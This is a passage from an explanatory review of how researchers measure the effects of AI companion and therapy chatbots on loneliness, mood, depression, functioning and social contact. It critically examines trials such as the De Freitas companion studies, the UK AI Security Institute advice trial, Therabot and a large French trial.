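| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI reduced loneliness by about as much as another person did. The comparison with doing nothing flatters every other activity, though, because the researchers told that group to sit alone without any device, human or pet, and this made people lonelier. The comparison with YouTube is weak too. Loneliness fell significantly after chatting with the AI and not quite significantly after YouTube, but with so few people that is poor evidence of a difference between the two. (The researchers also excluded about half of the 601 people they had recruited, mostly over one confusing comprehension question. They report similar results without those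 exclusions.)

In a second experiment, which lasted a week, the 314 people who completed the chatbot condition talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day, and 362 others only reported their loneliness once a day. The chatbot users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before chatting and 30.7 after, a fall of 0.20 SD. Their ratings after chatting were significantly lower than the comparison group's on four of the seven days.

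Loneliness also declined over the week among people who did not use the chatbot, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. Judging by the reported differences, this comparison group's average loneliness score was roughly 35 or 36. Chatbot users averaged 36.6 before their chats, which is about the same, so the relief from a chat seems to have worn off by the next day.

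In these experiments, "reduces loneliness" means that people rate their loneliness lower for a while after a chat. The working paper's abstract said that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The abstract of the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), is more precise and refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

There are still good reasons to take that result seriously. Loneliness is unpleasant while it lasts, and the companion relieved it on each of seven days, at an hour when a friend might not have been free. De Freitas and colleagues registered their experiments in advance and published the data. Because rating loneliness before the chat could tell people what the study is about, they ran a further experiment with 713 people and asked only afterwards. Those who had talked to the companion were 0.40 SD less lonely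 than those who had talked to the restricted bot. The restricted bot had not made people noticeably lonelier in the previous experiment, so frustration with it probably doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers limit their result to "momentary feelings of loneliness" over a day or a week, in a passage quoted by Stanford Social Innovation Review. Stefano Puntoni, one of the four, told Knowledge at Wharton that long-term use might keep people from seeking real connections. Li accepts that people feel better right after a chat, but told 404 Media that "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard". The two teams mostly agree about the facts but differ over how much a short-lived improvement is worth.

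### Knowing which group one is in

In drug trials, investigators often give the comparison group a dummy pill so that nobody knows who is taking the real drug, a practice called *blinding*. People who talk to a companion chatbot every day can't be blinded in this way because they know they are using it. Someone who has just confided in a friendly chatbot can also easily guess what answer the researchers hope for when asked about loneliness.

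*Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* cites evidence that patients who know their treatment may exaggerate its effect by 0.56 SD because of expectations, hunches or politeness. That is larger than any of the loneliness effects De Freitas and colleagues found, so in principle the bias could account for all of them. But the size of the bias is uncertain. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a systematic review, pooled comparisons covering 3,732 trials with yes-or-no outcomes. The ratio was 0.90, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.05, where 1 means that blinding patients and staff makes no difference. Most of the underlying studies were of poor quality.

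De Freitas and colleagues found that people who chatted with the AI for 15 minutes ended up less lonely than they had predicted, which counts against a simple expectation effect. Their attempt to separate the effect of belief from the effect of the conversation is less convincing. They told some people that the AI was a human, but analysed only the 37% who believed it. Those may well be the people whose conversations went best.

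A cleaner approach is to randomise what people are told about the source of their support. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, did this in a nine-week online therapy programme. Participants received written feedback from either a therapist or an AI whose messages a psychologist had checked. Within each group, the researchers told some people the truth about the source and others the opposite. Before treatment, participants considered human feedback more credible, but what the researchers told them about the source had no detectable effect on their symptoms. This suggests that beliefs may affect ratings of a helper more than they affect the person's own condition. However, the comparison involved only about 88 people on each side, and weekly feedback on exercises is quite unlike a nightly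 chat with a companion chatbot.

In a study of harm, participants' expectations can bias their self-reports in either direction. People who like the idea of an AI friend may report feeling better than they do, while people who have read that ChatGPT makes its users lonely may pay more attention to their own loneliness. *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning* argues that generative AI could strengthen both placebo effects and *nocebo* effects, which are harms that come from expecting harm. Investigators can limit this bias, but not remove it, by describing all the activities neutrally, asking participants what they expect before assigning them to an activity, and asking at the end what they thought the study was about. If the study is about chatbot design, it also helps to compare two chatbots that look equally appealing.

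### Fading, boredom and missing ratings

People get used to a chatbot. In the week-long experiment, loneliness fell most after the first chat, then by a smaller, steady amount on each of the other six days. A week may be too short for boredom to set in. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a four-week pilot in which some students eventually found the chatbot's replies "generic or repetitive". In a UK trial, mood gains faded over 20 sessions.

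Mood ratings collected only when people chat can make a chatbot's average benefit appear to grow, because people who stop chatting also stop rating. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial of 1,600 users, chatting lifts mood by 0.30 SD for half of them and does nothing for the other half, who quit after a week. The average lift per chat will then double from 0.15 to 0.30 SD, although nobody benefits more than before. Asking all participants to rate their mood at the same times, whether or not they still use the chatbot, avoids this problem.

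### Relief that keeps a habit going

More troublingly, the relief people feel after a conversation may be real and still harm them. Smokers feel better after a cigarette, so mood ratings taken before and after each one would probably make smoking look like a treatment for irritability. Similarly, someone who chats with a companion chatbot every lonely evening may feel better each time and so go out less.

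Before-and-after ratings can show more improvement per chat while a user is getting worse. For example, a user's loneliness before chatting might rise from 40 to 50 over a month, while the score after each chat rises from 34 to 40. The relief per chat has grown from six points to ten, but the user is lonelier both before and after. Investigators should therefore report the ratings from before each chat separately and compare them with ratings from people who don't use the chatbot. In the week-long De Freitas experiment, the ratings from before each chat showed no sign of harm.

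Deng and colleagues think that the relief their participants felt while chatting with a companion chatbot masked deterioration. The participants chatted daily for a week and then stopped for a week. Their mood rose during the daily sessions. Scores on a depression questionnaire fell over the first week in two of the more distressed subgroups, and in one of these they rose again after people stopped. But that subgroup had only ten members, and the study had no comparison group. The statistics reported for the rebound are also inconsistent, because a Z value of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, not the reported 0.04. Even if the rebound is real, it could mean that the chatbot had been helping.

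The worry is clearer in one user's interview than in the scores. The user felt comforted while chatting, then noticed a preference for the character over people, "and that realization feels bad". Dunigan Folk worked on *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), a 12-month survey of chatbot use and loneliness. He told 404 Media that chatbots might be "social junk food", although he called the link between chatbot use and later isolation small.

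### When mood is the right outcome

Mood can still be the right outcome to measure. If a company says that its chatbot calms people before an exam or gets them through a bad night, a trial should measure how they feel in the next hour. A loneliness score two weeks later wouldn't test that claim. Some harms are also brief. Another of Deng and colleagues' interviewees argued with a harsh character whose messages fuelled their anger, and said it stayed "in my head" afterwards. A rating an hour after the chat could pick that up, but a monthly questionnaire might miss it.

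Mood can also support a much broader claim if investigators sample it properly. In the invented trial, they could ask both groups to rate their mood at the same random times, through an app unconnected to the chatbot, and compare the averages over the fourth week. Those averages would include hours away from the chatbot and people who had stopped using it. If average mood were clearly lower in the chatbot group, and differences in expectations didn't seem to explain the gap, the lower mood would itself count as harm, because people who feel worse for most of the day are worse off even if they enjoy every chat.

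## Symptom and wellbeing questionnaires

A symptom questionnaire takes only a few minutes because people summarize their own symptoms, usually over the past two weeks, whereas sampling someone's mood for a week takes dozens of phone prompts. People's memories are imperfect, but clinicians have used the same questionnaires for years, so researchers have some idea of what a given score means.

### The main instruments

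The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) covers nine symptoms of depression, and the GAD-7 covers seven symptoms of generalised anxiety, such as uncontrollable worry. For each symptom, people mark how often it has bothered them, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The PHQ-2 and GAD-2 are the first two questions of the longer forms.

The WHO-5, from the World Health Organization, measures wellbeing with five positive statements, such as one about waking up rested. People rate how much of the time each was true, from 0 to 5, and investigators multiply the total by four to get a score from 0 to 100. Higher scores are better, unlike on the other scales in this section. The UCLA loneliness scales include questions such as how often people feel left out. The full version has 20 questions, but researchers often use shorter ones.

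| Instrument | Range | Recall period | Cut-off | Smallest change held to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (9 questions) | 0–27 | Two weeks | 10 or more | 5 |
| PHQ-2 (2 questions) | 0–6 | Two weeks | 3 or more | No agreed figure; 2 in one large trial |
| GAD-7 (7 questions) | 0–21 | Two weeks | 10 or more, sometimes 8 | About 4 |
| GAD-2 (2 questions) | 0–6 | Two weeks | 3 or more | No agreed figure; 2 in the same trial |
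| WHO-5 (5 questions) | 0–100 | Two weeks | 50 or less | 10 |
| UCLA (20 questions) | 20–80 | None stated | None agreed | None agreed |
| UCLA (3 questions) | 3–9 | None stated | Often 6 or more | None agreed |

A *cut-off* is the score at which investigators start counting someone as probably having a clinical problem, but many people who reach it may not have one. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 are depressed, and that a questionnaire flags 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. It will flag 45 people correctly and 95 wrongly. That is acceptable for screening, where a doctor then talks to everyone flagged, but a trial that reports "cases of depression" from a questionnaire alone can include many people who would not be diagnosed with depression.

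The *smallest important change* is the smallest change that people would notice and care about. Researchers often estimate it by asking patients whether they feel better, then measuring how much scores changed among those who improved slightly. Most of these patients were ill and in treatment, so applying the same figure to healthy adults who are getting worse is questionable. Loneliness has no agreed figure, although it is a common outcome in studies of companion chatbots. Researchers therefore can't tell from the scale alone whether the 9% fall among students who texted a stranger was large enough to matter to them.

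### One respondent, scored twice

Suppose that somebody in the chatbot group of the invented trial fills in the PHQ-9 at the start and again on day 28.

| Symptom | Start | Day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 1 | 1 |
| Low mood or hopelessness | 1 | 2 |
| Sleeping badly or too much | 2 | 3 |
| Tiredness | 2 | 3 |
| Poor appetite or overeating | 0 | 1 |
| Feeling like a failure | 1 | 1 |
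| Trouble concentrating | 1 | 1 |
| Being slowed down or restless | 0 | 0 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **12** |

The PHQ-9 total has passed the cut-off of 10. The PHQ-2 score (the first two rows) has also passed its cut-off, rising from 2 to 3 because of a single answer. But the PHQ-9 total rose by only four points, less than the five considered important. The same person's WHO-5 score might fall from 52 to 44, which also passes its cut-off but is less than the smallest important change.

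Half of the rise comes from the items on sleep and tiredness. The cause could be late-night chats with the companion or something unrelated, such as a neighbour's new baby. The total also counts a point for overeating the same as a point for thoughts of death (the last item), so investigators who use the PHQ-9 need a plan for contacting anyone who marks that item, whatever their total.

### Means, cut-offs and reliable deterioration

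The simplest analysis compares the two groups' mean scores. If the chatbot group averages 6.5 on day 28, the comparison group averages 6.0 and the SD is 5, the difference is 0.10 SD. This analysis uses everyone's score, but the mean can hide a few people who got much worse.

Investigators can instead count how many people cross the cut-off. The result is easier to picture, but a trial needs more people when each score is reduced to yes or no. It can also make the same effect sound bigger. Malay Mail (2026) quotes a survey of 20,847 US adults in which greater AI use went with "modest increases in depressive symptoms", while the odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher among daily users. These descriptions are compatible, because if 10% of non-users are above the cut-off and scores follow a bell curve, moving everyone up by only 0.14 SD puts 12.6% above it, which raises the odds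 by 30%.

A third approach is to count *reliable deterioration*, a worsening in one person's score too large to put down to measurement error. The usual test is the reliable change index, which the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax published in 1991:

reliable change index = (score after − score before) / (SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability)))

The denominator is the typical size of the difference between two scores from a person who hasn't changed. It includes a 2 because both scores contain noise. With an SD of 5 and a reliability of 0.84, which is realistic for the PHQ-9, the denominator is 5 × √0.32, or 2.83 points. The respondent's index is therefore 4 / 2.83 = 1.41. By convention, a change is reliable if the index is above 1.96, which here requires a rise of at least six points.

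The methods can disagree about the same people:

| PHQ-9 score | Crosses the cut-off of 10 | Rises by at least 5 | Reliable deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 to 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 14 to 20 | No, already above it | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the most worrying for a study of harm. People who were already depressed before they used the app can't cross the cut-off by getting worse, so a trial that only counts crossings will miss any harm to them.

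Reliable deterioration also produces false positives. Even if nobody truly changes, noise will push about 2.5% of people past the threshold for worsening, or 40 people in a group of 1,600. A count of deteriorated users is therefore hard to interpret without the same count from a comparison group. Researchers can calculate both the mean difference and the count of deteriorated people from the same forms, so there's little reason to report only one.

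### The UK advice trial

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, reported both in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The trial's 2,302 participants were adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered some questions about it, and then had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

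The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions. In eight, people talked to GPT-4o about a problem they had chosen. Those eight covered every combination of three settings: an ordinary or a safety-oriented prompt, general or concrete advice, and access or no access to the person's details. In the ninth, people talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

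The primary outcome was whether people had followed the advice. Of those who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% of those who discussed a hobby. Among people who discussed a problem, the rate was 77.7% if the model had their personal details and 73.6% if it didn't. More than 60% followed advice even on high-stakes matters, such as a career move.

Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing with a single score that combined 90 questions. These included the PHQ-2, GAD-2 and WHO-5, along with questions on sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life. One unit of the score is roughly one standard deviation. Participants answered the questions before the chat, straight after it and at follow-up.

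| Time | Problem chat compared with hobby chat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

(These are Bayesian intervals. Unlike a confidence interval, such an interval can be read as having a 95% chance of containing the true value, if the statistical model is right.)

The first result is less alarming than it sounds. The abstract describes a temporary reduction in wellbeing, but elsewhere Luettgau and colleagues write that conversations temporarily boosted wellbeing. Both can be true if people felt better after either kind of chat but, as one would expect, less so after discussing a problem. Also, a 20-minute chat can't change how often somebody felt down over the previous fortnight. If answers to the two-week questions changed straight after the chat, presumably talking about a problem had changed how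 people remembered the fortnight.

The follow-up result is more useful, because by then the two-week recall period fell after the conversation. It makes an average harm of more than about 0.07 SD unlikely, relative to chatting about a hobby. The estimate is very precise for a comparison group of about 256 people because scores on such a long questionnaire were very stable (the correlations between sessions were at least 0.89). However, a single score can hide changes in its parts. This one accounted for only 27.3% of the variation in people's answers, so it might barely change for somebody whose sleep got much worse.

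Luettgau and colleagues also checked for individual harm by counting people whose PHQ-2 or GAD-2 score went from below 3 to 3 or more, and people whose score rose by at least two points, which they treated as reliable deterioration. About 6–8% of participants in each condition got worse by these measures, with no clear differences between conditions. Without the hobby group for comparison, the study could have seemed to show that ChatGPT's advice made about 7% of people worse.

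On such a short scale, a two-point rise may not be a reliable change. If the SD is 1.5 and the reliability is 0.80, the Jacobson-Truax formula requires a rise of 1.9 points, so two is just enough. If the reliability is 0.70, it requires 2.3, which in practice means three points. The hobby group was also too small for a precise comparison of deterioration rates. If 7% deteriorated in both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 3.4 percentage points either way. The trial could therefore have missed a harm that affected one extra person in 30.

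### What the hobby chat and the filter imply

Because people in the comparison group also talked to GPT-4o, the trial tested the effect of the conversation topic. Like the MIT and OpenAI trial, it can't show whether people would have been better off asking a friend or doing nothing.

The hobby group also received advice. GPT-4o gave them roughly 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, and most people reported following it. Those who followed hobby advice gained at least as much wellbeing as those who followed advice about a problem. Luettgau and colleagues point out that acting on advice might be good for people generally, or that people who are ready to change something might both follow advice and feel better. It could also be that some participants report whatever they think the researchers expect.

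The researchers also had a second model check every GPT-4o reply before participants saw it. If it flagged a reply as harmful, GPT-4o had to write another. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one of these.

This probably made little difference to the averages. Even if all 22 people had got worse by two SDs, the mean would have moved by about 0.02 SD. But the filter removed the replies most likely to cause rare, serious harm, so the trial provides little evidence about such harm from ordinary ChatGPT, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that crises have been reported after long use by vulnerable people, whereas their trial tested one short chat in the general population. The chance of seeing a bad reply grows with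 use. If every conversation carried the same independent 0.96% chance, someone who had one conversation a day for four weeks would have about a 24% chance of seeing at least one bad reply.

The professionals who rated example replies for training the filter showed only slight to fair agreement on what was harmful (a kappa of 0.11 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The researchers excluded the least consistent raters and discarded examples on which ratings differed too much. This made the training data more consistent, but the filter may be less reliable on borderline replies on which experts disagree.

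### Trials designed to find a benefit

Researchers who develop therapeutic chatbots use many of the same questionnaires, but to look for improvement. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the best-known example, a trial of the generative therapy chatbot Therabot. Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave Therabot to 106 of them for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

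According to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, average PHQ-9 scores fell over four weeks by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waiting list. At eight weeks, they were 7.93 and 4.22 points below the starting scores. DHInsights reports the result as a 51% drop in depression symptoms among Therabot users. That figure is the change within one group, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. At four weeks, the waiting list group had improved 43% as much as the Therabot group. The difference due to assignment was 3.5 points, which is still a large effect (nearly 0.6 SD of the change scores). Part of it may come from expectations, since everyone knew which group they were in.

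The National Elf Service's account of the Therabot study does not include a count of people who got worse, but its averages and SDs allow a rough estimate. If changes in score followed a bell curve, about 3% of Therabot users would have worsened by five points or more, compared with 10% of people on the waiting list. This suggests, but does not establish, that Therabot prevented more deterioration than it caused. The estimate could miss a handful of people who reacted very badly, because they would not follow the bell curve, and a safety analysis is supposed to find those people. Someone with the individual scores could count everyone who got worse in minutes.

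Heinz and colleagues monitored safety by having trained staff read Therabot's messages after it sent them. The staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. These figures help in judging how much supervision such a chatbot needs, but they can't show whether Therabot increased the number of crises, because people on the waiting list had no conversations for staff to read. The trial's results apply to Therabot with staff watching, much as the UK results apply to GPT-4o with a filter.

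*AI for Proactive Mental Health* reports gains in positive mood from a trial of the Flourish app with 486 students at three US institutions. Half got the app for six weeks, with instructions to use it at least twice a week, and the others joined a waiting list. Three of the six researchers, including both corresponding authors, worked for or held shares in the company behind the app. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster with the app. Flourishing, a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships, declined slightly in the waiting-list group and held steady in the app group. Depression, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the groups.

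The researchers think this is partly because the students were not clinically ill at the start. That is a good explanation for finding no benefit, since someone who scores 2 on the PHQ-9 can improve by at most two points, but not for finding no harm, since the same person's score could rise by 25 points. The null result is therefore mildly reassuring about average harm. But a simple comparison of final scores among 486 people would detect only differences of about 0.25 SD or more, and the trial's main results are trends in group averages, which could hide a few students who became seriously depressed.

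### Delusions and mania

None of these questionnaires has a question about delusions, which are among the most alarming harms in the cases reported in the media. A user who comes to believe that a chatbot has chosen them for a secret mission may still sleep and eat well and score only 3 out of 27 on the PHQ-9.

Mania is a particular problem for wellbeing questionnaires because it can look like an improvement. People in the early stages of a manic episode often feel cheerful and energetic and don't miss the sleep they're losing. Two of the five WHO-5 statements are about feeling cheerful and feeling active. If a chatbot triggered mania in a few users, a trial with the WHO-5 as its primary outcome might record them as improved.

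One screening questionnaire for psychosis, the PQ-B, has 21 questions about unusual experiences that can precede psychosis and asks how distressing each experience is. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) gave it to Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. Of the 952 people in the analysis, 267 (28%) had a distress score of 20 or more, which the researchers classed as elevated risk. Far fewer than 28% of young adults develop psychosis, and Buck and Maheux stress that only a clinician's assessment can establish that someone is at high risk.

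People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI, but among the 846 people who had, those at elevated risk used it more often and in more personal ways. The researchers also wrote 16 statements about delusion-like experiences involving AI, and the table gives the share of people who agreed with each of a selection of them.

| Response | Low risk (605 people) | Elevated risk (241 people) |
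|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% |
| Sees an AI as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% |
| AI has shown me how others try to control my actions | 6.1% | 25.3% |
| I've found hidden truths about the world through AI | 3.6% | 17.8% |
| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 3.1% | 17.0% |
| AI systems use people's data to influence world events | 10.6% | 27.0% |

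Depression and anxiety scales would have missed all of this, but the results don't show that AI causes delusions. People who already believe that others are plotting against them will probably agree that AI has helped them see it, so some of the association is built into the questions. Buck and Maheux acknowledge this possible overlap and note that a survey at a single point in time can't establish the direction of influence. The last statement in the table also isn't clearly delusional, since many people who follow the news might agree with it.

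The PQ-B could also miss some of the users who matter most in a chatbot study, because its score depends on distress. Somebody delighted by a grand discovery they've made with ChatGPT may score lower than somebody mildly troubled by odd noises. The investigators in the invented trial should look at reported experiences as well as the distress score, add questions about mania, and have a clinician interview anyone in either group whose answers are worrying. A friend or relative may also notice a worrying change that the user sees as an awakening.

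### High scores and the order of events

Surveys regularly find more symptoms among people who use chatbots. Researchers at Rutgers University and Harvard Medical School published a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026. A Ukrainian news report, *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів* (24 Канал, 2026), gives the main figures. About 34% had ever used generative AI for help with a mental health problem, and 27% had done so in the past month. After statistical adjustment, the recent users had 2.29 times the odds of clinically significant depressive symptoms and 1.88 times the odds of anxiety symptoms.

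An odds ratio of 2.29 could arise even if chatbots had no effect on anybody. Suppose that 450 of the 1,500 people were depressed before they tried a chatbot, and that 39% of them turned to one for support, compared with 22% of the others. There would then be about 405 recent users, or 27% of the sample, which matches the survey. About 43% of the users and 25% of the non-users would be depressed, which gives an odds ratio of roughly 2.3.

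This explanation is especially plausible because the survey question was about using AI for mental health support, which people with nothing troubling them have little reason to do. A survey of people who had recently visited a therapist would also show high depression scores. In *Треть молодых людей обращались к чат-ботам за психологической поддержкой*, a summary of the study, the Russian doctor Хусаинов (2026) also considers it more likely that distress leads people to chatbots than the reverse.

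According to 24 Канал, the chatbot users were also 50% more likely to seek support from friends and 63% more likely to seek it from family. We would expect this if unhappy people look for help wherever they can find it. It fits less well with the idea that these users had replaced their friends with a chatbot, although the survey can't rule that out for some of them.

None of this shows that the chatbots were harmless. Some people may have turned to one because they felt low and then felt worse because of it. Even in a bigger survey, their scores would look the same as those of people who were low but weren't harmed. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) reports on nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI about their health had 52% higher odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46% higher odds for depression. Chance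 is an unlikely explanation with that many people, but anxious people may ask more questions about their health.

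## Daily functioning, time with other people and dependence on the chatbot

Symptom questionnaires mostly measure how people feel, but a chatbot could also harm people by changing what they do. Someone who chats until three in the morning may feel fine and still miss a shift. Moderate depressive symptoms, such as a PHQ-9 score of 12, may also not keep a person from going to work every day. Psychologists use the term *functional impairment* for a reduced ability to work, study, care for oneself or keep up relationships.

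### Measuring functional impairment

The Work and Social Adjustment Scale (WSAS) has five questions, on work, running a home, social leisure, private leisure and relationships. People rate their impairment in each area from 0 to 8, so totals run from 0 to 40. *Measuring the Effect of the Early assessment Team (MEET)*, the protocol for a trial that uses the WSAS as its primary outcome, gives average scores of 25 for major depression, 15.5 for mild to moderate depression and 6.5 for symptoms below the clinical level.

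The World Health Organization's WHODAS 2.0 covers six areas: thinking, getting around, self-care, getting along with people, everyday activities and taking part in community life. The short version has two questions on each area. People rate their difficulty over the past 30 days from 0 to 4, for a total between 0 and 48. *Return to Work One Year after Moderate to Severe Traumatic Injury* treats 1–4 as mild disability, 5–9 as moderate and 10 or more as severe. These cutoffs look too low for a general sample, since someone who reported only mild difficulty on ten questions would be classed as severely disabled.

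Functioning only partly overlaps with distress. *The Protective Effect of Decentering* cites a correlation with a magnitude of 0.60 between WHODAS scores and psychological distress. Distress therefore accounts for about 36% of the variation in functioning, so a symptom scale could miss much of the rest.

The WSAS and WHODAS both ask people to attribute their difficulties to a cause, which is awkward in a chatbot trial. *Transdiagnostic Cognitive Control Training for Patients Waiting for Outpatient Psychotherapy* describes the WSAS as measuring impairment "attributable to an identified problem", and the WHODAS asks about difficulties due to health conditions. Someone who skips football because a companion chatbot is more fun isn't doing so because of a health condition, and may truthfully report no impairment. Naming the chatbot as the problem would be worse, because people in the comparison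 group don't use it and so can't say how much it has impaired them.

In the invented trial, the investigators should ask both groups how much trouble they have had with work, home and friends, whatever the reason. Comparing the randomised groups will show whether the chatbot was responsible, so participants don't need to judge that. The published averages no longer apply once the wording is changed, but a trial that compares two groups doesn't need them.

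Days missed at work or school don't require a rating, and an employer's records can confirm them, but they are infrequent. If adults miss half a day in four weeks on average, with an SD of 1.5 days, the smallest difference the invented trial can reliably detect (0.10 SD) is 0.15 days, or about one extra missed day for every seven people. The recall period also has to fit the trial. *Psychometric validation of a cognition and social participation bolt-on for the EQ-5D-5L* describes the Work Ability Index, which includes a question about sickness absence over the past year. Most of that year would fall before a four-week trial began.

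Sleep is probably a better outcome for a short trial. Late-night chatting can shorten sleep the same night, and a wristband can estimate how long participants slept without relying on their memory.

### Few chatbot studies use these scales

*The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* lists instruments for trials of therapy chatbots. Most are scales for depression, anxiety, stress and mood, and a few are for quality of life. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial of the Wysa chatbot among people waiting for therapy in London. Quality of life was a secondary outcome, and the results were similar in both groups, but the trial randomised only 76 people and lost 30 of them.

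*Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* used the WSAS to evaluate a digital therapy programme called ieso. Users' average score fell by 4.7 points, compared with 0.1 in a waiting group. However, the users started at 14.9 and the waiting group at 10.6, a difference far too large to be chance, so the users had more room to improve. The programme also combined software with human support, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of an unsupervised companion chatbot.

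In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for four weeks. They asked one question each about sleep quality, relationships, life satisfaction and behavioural activation (roughly, whether people get on with doing things). They also asked about grandiosity, an inflated view of oneself, which is sensible because mania can easily look like improvement on wellbeing scales. But the study had no comparison group, and three of its four researchers held positions at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Another study of Ash users, *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026), collected data at a single point in time, so it can't show whether their functioning changed.

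Neither the MIT and OpenAI trial nor the deactivation study, both of which examined ordinary chatbot use, used the WSAS or WHODAS as an outcome. In the deactivation study, Zhao and colleagues came closest by asking people how long they had worked. Two weeks without AI made no significant difference to working time (−0.05 SD), but someone without ChatGPT might work the same hours and finish fewer reports.

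### Counting contact with other people

Studies of chatbot harm more often measure one part of functioning, which is contact with other people.

| Measure | What people report | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lubben scale (short version, 0–30) | How many relatives and friends they hear from each month, can confide in and could ask for help | Networks change slowly |
| Meals alone | Lunches and dinners eaten alone in the past seven days | Depends heavily on who else lives in the home |
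| Meetings | How often they met friends or relatives from outside the household in the past seven days | Leaves out partners and flatmates |
| Hours in person | Average time per day spent with people face to face | Mixes friends with colleagues and customers |

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Les Malheurs du dîneur solitaire*, analyse a question about shared lunches and dinners that was added to a quarterly French survey in June 2025. Over the first three rounds, the answers correlated strongly with life satisfaction, happiness, depression and loneliness. This makes shared meals a promising indicator, although the correlations don't show that eating with others more often would make people happier.

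In Zhao and colleagues' deactivation study, two weeks without AI raised social support, measured with the Lubben scale, by 0.10 SD and the frequency of in-person contact by 0.18 SD. Emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly, so measures of mood alone would not have detected the social effects of giving up AI.

The groups dropped out at different rates, which is one reason for caution. About 86% of the people assigned to two weeks without AI completed the final survey, compared with 74% of those assigned to one day, probably because the first group could earn a bonus of $80 and the second less than $6. If the people who left the two-week group were lonelier than those who stayed, the benefit would look larger than it was.

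### The French trial

The French trial is one of the largest experiments on chatbots and wellbeing so far. It included 12,365 adults, according to Osmonbekov's Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026). The researchers asked half of them to talk about their personal life with a generative AI tool of their choice at least once a day for 28 days. They could discuss their day, their feelings or their worries for any length of time. The other half used AI as usual and noted each day whether they had discussed anything personal with it. This design is close to that of the invented trial.

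*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), a registered plan, did not predict whether daily chats with AI would help or harm users. The researchers reasoned that the chats might help people sort out their feelings and reconnect with others, or might encourage them to brood and replace time with other people.

The results favoured the pessimistic prediction. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the first four effects below, and Osmonbekov adds the last two. The wording comes from the trial's survey form, *Questionnaire*.

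| Outcome | How people reported it | Result in the chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | How lonely they had felt over two weeks (0–10), plus the three-question UCLA scale | Higher |
| Life satisfaction | One rating (0–10) | Lower |
| Depressive feeling | How depressed they had felt yesterday (0–10) | Higher |
| Dinners alone | Number in the past seven days | More |
| Time with friends and family | Number of meetings in the past seven days | Less |
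| Pleasantness of personal chats with AI | One rating (0–10) | Pleasant on average |

Neither the abstract nor the Fortune article gives the effects in SD units. The plan assumed that 8,000 people would finish, enough to detect a difference as small as 0.06 SD. Suppose the number of dinners eaten alone has an SD of 2.5 a week. An effect of 0.06 SD would then mean one more dinner alone about every seven weeks. An effect of 0.30 SD would mean three more every four weeks, which many people would notice. The trial is strong evidence about the direction of the average effect, but whether the typical user should worry also depends heavily on its size.

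The outcomes all moved in the same direction, but this is only somewhat reassuring because they are related. Lonely people tend to be dissatisfied with life and to eat alone, so a single change could affect every outcome in the table.

The plan calls meals and meetings measures of "objective loneliness", but they are still self-reported. Expectations probably distort them less than they distort loneliness ratings, since a person would have to misremember a number rather than just interpret a feeling differently. Reports of behaviour can still be wrong, though. Two weeks after the deactivation study, people who had given up AI for longer reported spending 0.43 SD less time on it than the others did. ChatGPT usage data from 326 participants showed no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell whether the self-reports were mistaken.

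Osmonbekov also reports that the chatbot group rated their personal conversations as more pleasant than the comparison group rated theirs. This is another case of people approving of a chatbot that didn't benefit them. The comparison isn't randomised, because only people who had personal conversations could rate them, and those in the comparison group had chosen to have them.

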